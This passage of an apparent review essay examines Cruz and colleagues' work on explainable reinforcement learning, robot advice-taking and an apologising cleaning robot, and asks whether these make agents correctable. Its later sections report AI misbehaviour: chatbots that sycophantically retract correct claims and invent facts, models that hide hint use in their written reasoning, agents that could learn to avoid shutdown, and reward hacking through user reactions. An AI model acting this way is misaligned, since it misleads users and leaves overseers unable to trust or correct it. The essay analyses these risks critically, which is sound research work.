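They also compared plain answers with *counterfactual explanations*, which say why the robot did not do something else. For example, the arm explained that it had not moved left because that had a 38.4% chance of success, while grabbing an object had 60.8%. Non-experts rated probability explanations 7.88 on average when they were counterfactual and 7.25 when they were plain. Experts preferred the plain ones, by 8.58 to 8.15. The paper says at one point that experts preferred technical explanations, which contradicts its averages.

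The difference between 1.94 and 7.56 is about twice the spread of the individual ratings, so non-experts almost certainly preferred the percentages. The smaller differences are less certain, because Cruz and colleagues tested whether the ratings for each explanation differed from 5, the middle of the scale, but not whether they differed from each other. The plain and counterfactual explanations were also about different actions, which makes their ratings harder to compare. A counterfactual contains two numbers for the reader to compare, which may be why it helped even with Q-values, where non-experts' average rating rose from 1.38 to 2.50.

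A bare Q-value is also a weak baseline, since nobody would expect a lay person to find "it has a Q-value of 0.621" useful. The survey did not include an ordinary explanation such as "this is the shortest way to the table". The participants only watched, so they had no task to use the explanations for, and they could not tell whether a percentage was right.

At least two of the percentages shown to participants do not match the published formula. Participants read that a Q-value of 0.744 meant a 95.8% chance, but the formula gives 93.6%. They also read that the arm's move to the right, with a Q-value of 0.237, had a 55.1% chance. With a total reward of 3, the formula subtracts 55.1 points from 100 and gives 44.9%, so someone probably reported the amount subtracted instead of the result. The ratings measure how useful an explanation sounds, and a false explanation can sound useful. Cruz and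 colleagues say that trust should be the ultimate goal of an explanation and that they did not measure it.

### Levels of explanation

Cruz's collaborators have a much more ambitious idea of what an agent should be able to explain. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations*, a paper Cruz co-wrote, argue that most methods give only "narrow" explanations of how one input led to one decision. They propose *Broad-XAI*, or broad explainable artificial intelligence, which would also cover the agent's motives, what it thinks others intend and what it thinks people expect of it. They sort explanations into levels, which an invented hospital robot that stops in a corridor can illustrate:

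- **Zero-order**, about its reaction: "My camera picked up someone ahead."
- **First-order**, about its current goal or priorities: "I am putting safety before speed at the moment."
- **Second-order**, about what others will do: "I expected the doctor to cross in front of me."
- **Nth-order**, about cultural expectations: "People expect me to keep out of the way of a doctor in a hurry."

The agent could also give a meta-explanation, about how it arrived at the explanation itself.

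Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, apply these levels to RL. They adapt the psychologists Böhm and Pfister's model of how people explain behaviour. In the adapted model, an outcome comes from an action or from an event outside the agent's control. The action comes from a goal, the goal from the agent's current disposition, and the disposition from what the agent perceives and what others expect of it. An agent could explain itself by following this chain back as far as the listener wants.

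Dazeley and colleagues discuss the probability of success under explanations of actions, which they class as zero-order, near the bottom of this scheme. Although Cruz calls his explanations "goal-driven", his agents have only one goal, which the designer chose. They can explain how an action serves that goal but not why they are pursuing it. Dazeley and colleagues argue that explaining a goal only becomes worthwhile when the agent has several to choose from. An agent with several objectives could explain that it chose a slower action because it was safer. Vamplew and Dazeley's work on multiple objectives would be most useful to Cruz for explanations of this kind.

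They also use "counterfactual" more strictly than the survey does. For them, "why didn't you go left?" calls for a *contrastive* explanation, which compares the chosen action with another. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the agent to go left, such as a closed door on the right. Cruz's percentages answer only the contrastive question. Even that question becomes hard to answer when there are many alternatives, such as the angles to which a self-driving car could turn its wheel, because the agent has to guess which one the person has in mind.

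Dazeley and colleagues suggest that the agent explain itself through a conversation, to avoid overwhelming people with information. The agent first checks whether the question's assumptions are true. If someone asks why it didn't catch the ball, for example, it checks whether it saw a ball. If the assumptions hold, it starts with the highest level of explanation and moves down until the person is satisfied.

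This is a research plan, and Dazeley and colleagues say they do not intend to build the system yet. In 2023 they knew of no RL work that explained an agent's dispositions, its expectations or outside events. The closest they found on dispositions was an agent for competitive games, which Cruz helped develop. It used its own probability of success to set a "mood" but could not explain how the mood affected its goal.

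In his talk slides, Cruz concludes that agents need to combine explanations about goals with explanations about what they perceive. Lee, Sandoval and Cruz (2025) take a step in this direction in *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using two existing techniques. One tests whether a concept chosen by a person affects a neural network's decisions. The other, reward decomposition, splits the reward into meaningful parts so that the agent can show which parts favoured an action. Lee and colleagues trained agents with different concepts and priorities in a simulated movement task and report that their method could tell the agents apart. Because they knew what each agent had learned to prioritise, they could check the explanations against the right answer, which the people in the 2022 survey could not do.

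## Whether explanation and advice together make an agent correctable and aligned

For explanation and advice to make an agent correctable and aligned, five things have to be true. The list is a reconstruction from Cruz's papers, none of which sets out the argument:

1. The explanation shows what the agent is doing.
2. The person can see from it what is wrong.
3. The person knows the right correction.
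4. The agent adopts the correction and keeps it.
5. Repeated corrections bring the agent's behaviour into line with what people want.

Cruz and colleagues say that explanations should show people what the agent is doing. They have partly tested this by checking three ways of computing the chance of success against one another. They assume that people can find mistakes this way. In the 2022 survey, people rated how useful an explanation sounded but were not asked to find a fault in the robot's behaviour.

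The advice papers assume that the adviser knows what to do. Bignold and colleagues taught their students the solution before the trial, and most other advisers were programs. The same papers tested whether agents take up and reuse advice, and found that they do, though the agents are designed to follow stored advice less over time. The last premise appears only in the special issue's editorial, as a hope. Bignold and colleagues measured learning speed and the trainer's time instead.

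Cruz has also mostly studied explanation and advice in separate experiments. In his main studies, no agent both took advice and reported its chance of success. The work on ripple-down rules is a partial exception, but the trainer was a program, so there was no person to understand the explanation.

### A robot that apologises

The closest thing to a working combination of explanation and advice is a simulated cleaning robot from Hadassah Harland's doctoral project. In *AI apology*, which Cruz and Vamplew co-wrote, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) put the robot in a living room drawn as a grid. Its main job is to collect the rubbish and return home, which earns 50 points, minus 1 for each step. It should also avoid leaving the table out of place or running over the cat's tail. It loses 50 points for failing at either, though it can cancel the table penalty by moving the table back. In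 both layouts of the room, it cannot do its job without moving the table or running over the cat's tail, so it has to find out which the user minds.

It does this in a repeating cycle:

- **Act.** The robot takes the best action under its current priorities.
- **Assess.** It checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for a side objective that has just gone wrong and takes the blame for it.
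- **Apologise.** It acknowledges that the user is upset, says what it did to cause this and promises to avoid doing it again. It then changes its priorities to match.

The robot's priorities depend on a minimum score for each objective. It tries to reach all the minimums before it improves any score further. A minimum of 0 for the cat means the robot should never run over the cat's tail, while a minimum of −50 means doing so doesn't matter. Harland and colleagues first trained the robot under all eight combinations of strict and lax minimums, then switched learning off. When the robot apologises, it changes only these minimums, so it needs no retraining. The change also lasts, and in this respect it is a better correction than persistent advice, which fades.

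Harland and colleagues ran ten trained robots from eight starting settings for ten episodes each, for a total of 800 episodes for each type of user in each layout.

| Harder to protect | User minds about | Apologies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table | 345 | Table safer, but job often unfinished |
| Table | Cat | 86 | Cat slightly safer |
| Table | Both | 345 | Table safer, cat less safe |
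| Cat | Table | 12 | Table already safe from most settings |
| Cat | Cat | 78 | Cat almost always safe, table out of place |
| Cat | Both | 800 | Table safe, cat run over every time |

The best result came from the user who cared only about the cat, in the layout where the cat was harder to protect. From most starting settings, one apology per robot was enough, and the robot went from running over the cat's tail in every episode to never doing so.

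Where the table was harder to protect, correcting the robot could stop it from doing its job. A fifteen-step route would have let the robot collect the rubbish and leave the table in place, but no robot had learned it. Some protected the table by repeating a useless action for 1,000 steps. Judging from the results, an apology also relaxed the minimum for everything the robot had not apologised for, including the job. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for a robot to give up its job when the harm would be serious. That is sensible, but here a user who wanted a tidy room and an undisturbed table got only one, when both were possible.

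The user who minded about both the table and the cat received an apology in every episode, but the robot kept running over the cat. After the first apology, the robot was scripted to say that it could not improve any further. Harland and colleagues report 99% accuracy for this case because the robot nearly always apologised for the right thing. Accuracy was much worse in the other layout, at 8% to 29% for the user who minded only about the cat. The researchers suspect that the robot confused the two causes because the table and the cat were close together.

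In the joint argument, the explanation comes first and helps a person choose a correction, but in the experiment the user only gets upset, and the robot works out the correction and explains it afterwards. The user is also a program, whose mood the robot can read perfectly and who never gets upset about anything else. If the robot had changed its priorities without explaining the change, the results would have been the same. So the experiment shows that an agent can adopt a correction and keep it, but not that explaining helps.

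The design does have one advantage: the user does not need to know the right correction, only to dislike the result. However, the designers have to list in advance every reason the user might be upset. If the robot knocks over a vase and vases are not on the list, it cannot identify what to apologise for or which priority to change.

### Reading the user's face

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, again with Cruz as a co-author, propose extending the method to real reactions, such as facial expressions and sounds. The agent would learn a range of policies in advance, start with the one most likely to suit the user, and switch if the user seemed unhappy. Leaving aside a threshold, their example of a rule for changing the priority of each objective is

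change in priority = α × reaction × (observed reward − ideal reward)

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose a higher reaction means a happier user, and the robot scored 4 for safety when the ideal was 10. The last term is −6. If the user's reaction is −2, the product is positive and safety becomes more important. If the reaction is +1, it becomes less important. That makes sense if the user saw what happened and didn't mind. But if the user is happy only because the damage went unnoticed, the agent will care less about safety next time.

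Harland and colleagues have not tested the proposal. They acknowledge that an agent that reviews itself could hide problems, and suggest that it explain how it decides on its updates. This suggestion is closer than anything in Cruz's own experiments to the idea that explanation should help people supervise correction.

### Apologies without repairs

A review by the same group, *AI Apology: A Critical Review of Apology in AI Systems* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), found 85 articles on apologies by AI systems from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 66 reported experiments with people and only two were technical, one on the group's own cleaning robot and the other on a simulator for running user studies. In the studies that used live robots, the robot followed a fixed script or a person controlled it behind the scenes.

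Harland and colleagues argue that to apologise properly, an agent must detect that something is wrong, attribute it to its own behaviour, explain it and adapt. They describe a "capability gap" between what systems say and what they can do, as when a robot promises to improve but has no means of changing its behaviour.

An apology can restore people's trust in a robot even if the robot hasn't improved. The review describes an earlier study by Robinette and colleagues of a robot guiding people in an emergency. After the robot had made a mistake, people were more likely to follow it if it apologised later instead of immediately. Those who received the later apology followed it almost as readily as people followed a robot that had performed well throughout. An explanation that restores trust without fixing the fault makes a person less likely to step in, whereas the argument for combining explanation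 with advice depends on explanations making people more likely to do so.

The review also points to the opposite problem, a system that accepts corrections too easily. Chatbots often apologise and withdraw a statement when a user objects, even if the statement was right, and may then invent facts to fit the correction. Harland and colleagues warn that similar behaviour in a physical machine could be dangerous. An agent that adopts every correction also adopts the person's mistakes, and Cruz's studies of inaccurate advice show how much harm such mistakes can do.

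### Whether people spot the mistake

Other groups have tested whether people correct a robot better when they can see what it is doing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm towards another hole if they thought it was about to make a mistake. For some, the arm moved *legibly*, exaggerating its path to make its target clear early. For others, it took the shortest path or a misleading one.

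The robot's competence significantly affected how well people judged when a correction was necessary, but legible motion did not. People missed 11.3% of the mistakes when the robot was on course to succeed in a quarter of its attempts, but only 2.8% when it was on course to succeed in three-quarters. They also corrected the better robot unnecessarily more often, in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse one. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

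The result is not strong evidence against explanation, because each combination of competence and motion had only ten people, and the task was so easy that they caught most mistakes. The result is a bigger problem for learning from corrections, because an agent that treats silence as approval will learn the mistakes people miss as correct behaviour.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Sometimes the robot did not reveal its guess. Otherwise it showed or spoke its best guess, or gave several possible objects with a confidence percentage for each. When the robot shared this information in any of these ways, its guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than when it did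 not. Belsare and colleagues take this as a sign that people had to make fewer corrections.

This study is the best evidence here that an explanation helps people correct a robot. It also suggests explaining the goal, since naming it was enough and adding percentages produced no significant further improvement. Those percentages measured how sure the robot was about what the person wanted, which is different from what Cruz's measure. Still, his agents report a number without stating the goal, which was the useful part in this study. The benefit was temporary, because people were correcting the robot's guess about the current object and its policy stayed the same.

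Compared with no feedback, only one display raised trust significantly, and only in the more cluttered of two tasks. That display, which put a box around the robot's best guess, raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In the other task, none of the displays significantly affected trust, although all of them improved coordination. Pierson and colleagues had also found, in their special-issue paper *Comparing explanations in RL*, that reported trust did not directly track performance. These studies suggest that trust, which Cruz calls the ultimate goal of an explanation, is a poor measure of whether the explanation helps anyone correct a robot.

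### Whether the correction helped

A person who corrects an agent also needs to know whether it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent play and marked what it should have done differently. The system then chose, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that agreed with the most corrections so far, and the participant could see the result.

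The new policy was not always better, since a policy can match a handful of corrections and still do worse elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues warned participants about this, but people still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Some participants received only a notice that the agent had changed. Others saw the old and new policies side by side, either on the same board, on a random board, or on a board chosen to show the difference. The chosen board helped people most in judging whether the agent had improved, especially when it had become worse.

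The study fills a gap in the joint argument. An explanation of a single action shows a person little about how a correction has changed the rest of the agent's behaviour, so people also need to see that change. But Solomon and colleagues picked the most revealing board by computing which one produced the largest difference in score, which required knowing the correct scoring rule. People usually correct an agent because nobody has managed to write that rule down. A practical system could instead choose situations in which the two policies act most differently and let the person decide which is better.

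### Objections from AI safety

Cruz's explanations take the agent's goal for granted, so they can be accurate even when the goal is wrong. If a cleaning robot's only goal is to collect rubbish, it can truthfully report a 95% chance of success while it drives over the cat. That confidence can still alert the owner to the problem if the robot also says what it means by success. An owner who hears "I have a 95% chance of collecting the rubbish" can work out that the robot's goal doesn't include avoiding the cat. An agent with several objectives could also show which one it is neglecting, unless the designers had left that objective out.

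Another worry is that people may be unable to judge a system more capable than they are. Safety researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*, and Harland and colleagues name it as a risk of their own proposal. Cruz's experiments avoid it because the researchers already knew what a good solution looked like. One reply is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, a person doesn't need to understand route planning to object when a robot runs over a cat. This reply works well for household robots, whose mistakes are mostly quick and visible, but poorly for systems whose mistakes are slow, hidden or technical, because people can't object to harm they don't notice.

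A system may also give misleading reasons. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions for language models. The models often used a hint to reach their answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Cruz's agents are much less exposed to this problem because they compute their chance of success by a fixed method and cannot choose a more flattering number, though the number can still be wrong. This protection depends on the explanation being so limited. An agent that could hold the kind of conversation that Dazeley and colleagues propose would have far more room to mislead.

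The hardest objection is that an agent may accept advice on how to do its task and still resist being switched off or given a different goal, since either could reduce its reward. Simple agents need not resist. A Q-learning agent updates its estimates as though it will take the best next action, even if a person then makes it do something else. Being overruled therefore doesn't lower its estimate of a situation, and it has no reason to avoid the person. But if the agent records shutdown as the end of the episode, with no more reward to come, it will learn to avoid situations that lead to shutdown.

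The apologising robot could not learn to resist correction, because Harland and colleagues switched off its learning before it met a user. But one version of their 2024 proposal uses the person's reaction as a reward. An agent that learned this way could earn reward by keeping people happy, whether or not it behaved as they would want if they knew everything. Safety researchers call this shortcut *reward hacking*, and Harland and colleagues acknowledge the risk. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would accept shutdown or a new goal when doing so would leave it worse off.

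### Comparison with language models

People also advise language models, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare two answers to the same question. A second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. In Cruz's terms, this is closest to evaluative advice, but the second network can also score answers to questions nobody has judged. The effect also remains after people stop giving feedback, unlike the effect of stored advice. The method does not require explanation, since people can compare two answers without knowing why the model gave them.

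Harland and colleagues object that such training settles on one fixed compromise for everyone, although people want different things and change their minds. They would rather have a system learn several policies and switch between them, for example to make a chatbot funnier or more cautious. Chatbots are less fixed than this objection implies, because users can ask for a different style. It would also be hard to list separate objectives for everything people ask a chatbot to do. The switching method looks more promising for a robot with a few well-understood jobs.

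Cruz has begun to work with language models. UNSW's *Select Publications* includes a 2024 paper he co-wrote on how language models and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items, could contribute to robot safety. A 2025 paper is about a system for supervising a robot's output and the performance of its language model. A language model could make it easy for one robot to both explain itself and take corrections in ordinary speech. But the robot's explanations would no longer come from a fixed formula, which would bring the problem that Chen and colleagues found into Cruz's field.
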